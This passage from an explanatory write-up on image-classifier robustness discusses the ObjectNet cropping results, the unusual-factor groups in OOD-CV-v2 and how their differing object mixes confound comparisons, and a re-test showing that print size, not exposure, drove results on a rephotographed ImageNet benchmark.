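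*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) soon disputed the size of the drop because the classifiers had been given whole, cluttered scenes. It argued that finding an object in a scene is a different task from naming one that has already been isolated, and that a test of recognition should use only the part of the picture inside a box drawn around the object.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) found that accuracy was about 10 to 15% higher with boxes than in the original results on full pictures. The gain was 20 to 30% when the study used its own code for both conditions, because that code scored lower on full pictures than the original results, possibly for lack of data augmentation (here, extra altered copies of a picture). For bananas, accuracy was 26.88% on the full picture and 70.3% inside the box. The study also found that even if 25% were added to the best original results,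 classifiers would still do worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

Cropping enlarges the object, removes most of the background and cuts out other objects that the classifier might reasonably have named, so a large gain from cropping doesn't show which of these changes helped. Comparing the cropped score with an ImageNet score is also unfair unless the ImageNet photographs are cropped too, since many of them contain several objects. The full-picture score is more relevant to an app that labels whatever a user photographs, and the cropped score to a system in which another program has already located the object. Both sets of figures are for networks from 2021 or earlier and don't show how current models would do.

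### Photographs sorted by factor

Another way to study real images is to collect photographs that are each unusual in one respect, group them by that respect, and compare accuracy across the groups. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *OOD-CV-v2* for ten categories, mostly vehicles and furniture. They searched Google and Baidu for phrases such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman", then removed pictures that were unusual in more than one way. They also removed training pictures that looked too similar to the test pictures.

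The test set has 3,887 ordinary images and 13,762 unusual ones:

| What is unusual | Images |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | 1,643 |
| Pose | 1,426 |
| Shape | 2,250 |
| Texture | 1,382 |
| Weather | 1,282 |
| Partly hidden object | 5,779 |

Zhao and colleagues made the last group by pasting animals, plants and people over existing pictures, covering 40 to 60% of each object, so it is a post-processing control rather than a set of found photographs.

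In the experiments, some factors lowered performance much more than others, and their ranking depended on whether the model had to name an object, locate it or estimate its pose. Training on strongly altered pictures helped only slightly and sometimes made results worse. There was no significant difference in robustness between convolutional networks and transformers. ResNet-50 was right on about 85% of the ordinary images but did considerably worse on the unusual ones.

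This confirms that the kinds of change used in rendered tests are also associated with errors in real photographs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of each factor, because the groups contain different mixes of objects. Chairs, sofas and dining tables make up 51% of the images with unusual texture but only 6% of those with unusual weather, since few people photograph furniture in the snow. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 70% of furniture images and 90% of vehicle images, and neither texture nor weather has any effect. It would score about 80% on the texture group and 89% on the weather group. Texture would appear to reduce accuracy by 9 points more than weather, purely because of the mix of objects.

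Comparing chairs only with chairs would remove this particular problem. But a car shaped like a hot dog probably also has an unusual colour and stands in an unusual place, and a person sorting pictures can't notice every such difference. In symbols, sorting gives

average accuracy on photographs with the factor − average accuracy on photographs without it

while a control gives the average, over many scenes φ, of

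(1 if the answer on g(φ) is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the answer on φ is right, otherwise 0)

Sorting real photographs by a factor such as pose shows whether that factor is associated with errors in the kind of images people take. Rendering the same scene with only that factor changed can then test whether it causes the errors, because differences between scenes cancel out in a paired comparison.

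Whether a pose or shape is unusual also depends on the training data. Zhao and colleagues made part of the pose and shape groups by leaving certain poses and shapes out of the training set. A model trained on billions of online pictures has probably seen many of them, so its score would measure something different.

### Printing the same picture larger

Changes to real scenes can have side effects, just as changes to rendered ones can. ImageNet-ES Diverse is a collection of printed and rephotographed ImageNet pictures on which Lens had easily beaten automatic exposure. Yuan and colleagues re-tested the set-up behind it to find out whether that advantage came from the lighting and camera settings or from the way the pictures were printed and photographed.

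They printed 20 of the original 1,000 test pictures and photographed them at five light levels, using the same 27 manual exposure settings as before. In one version, each pixel of the source file became one dot at 600 dots per inch, so a typical picture 500 pixels wide was only about 2 centimetres wide on paper. In another, every picture was 13 centimetres wide. The researchers photographed each version both with a 28 mm lens setting and zoomed in. These are the average accuracies of twelve model configurations:

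| Set-up | Auto exposure | Lens | Best exposure for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small print, 28 mm | 53.89% | 52.33% | 79.17% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.94% | 59.50% | 81.33% |
| Large print, 28 mm | 86.31% | 85.08% | 94.67% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.61% | 87.00% | 95.75% |
| Original benchmark, same 20 pictures | 28.43% | 49.03% | 74.58% |

With auto exposure, printing the picture larger raised accuracy by 32 points, while zooming in on the small print raised it by only 7. The zoomed photograph of a small print was about 840 pixels wide after cropping, far more than most of these classifiers use, so the detail must have been lost mainly in printing. Printers mix colours from patterns of tiny dots, and one dot per pixel is too few to form such a pattern.

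Lens was about 20 points better than auto exposure on the original photographs and slightly worse in all four new set-ups. Lens's accuracy was similar on the original photographs (49%) and the new small prints (52%). Its advantage disappeared because auto exposure's accuracy nearly doubled. With only 20 pictures, the differences of 1 or 2 points in the new set-ups are too small to show that auto exposure is better.

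The re-test doesn't explain why auto exposure did so badly in the original benchmark. The small-print set-up was meant to imitate that benchmark and produced crops of a similar size, but auto exposure scored 25 points higher in the re-test. Besides the metering problem described earlier, Yuan and colleagues suggest differences in print quality, illumination and camera hardware as possible causes.

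They also photographed four real objects, scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars, under three kinds of lighting. Accuracy averaged 62.5% with auto exposure and 51.4% with Lens. Each model was tested on only 12 combinations of object and light, so the difference is little more than one combination per model. Using the correct answer to choose the best of 288 exposures gave 97.9%, but this was partly luck. For example, any of 118 dog breeds counted as correct for the dog, so a classifier with 288 attempts had many chances to name one by accident.

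A researcher who rephotographs prints can detect the size problem before collecting a full dataset. Running the classifier on the original files, and then on photographs of small and large prints taken under the same good light, shows how much printing lowers accuracy. If accuracy is much higher on the large prints than on the small ones, the benchmark needs larger prints before it can measure the effect of exposure.
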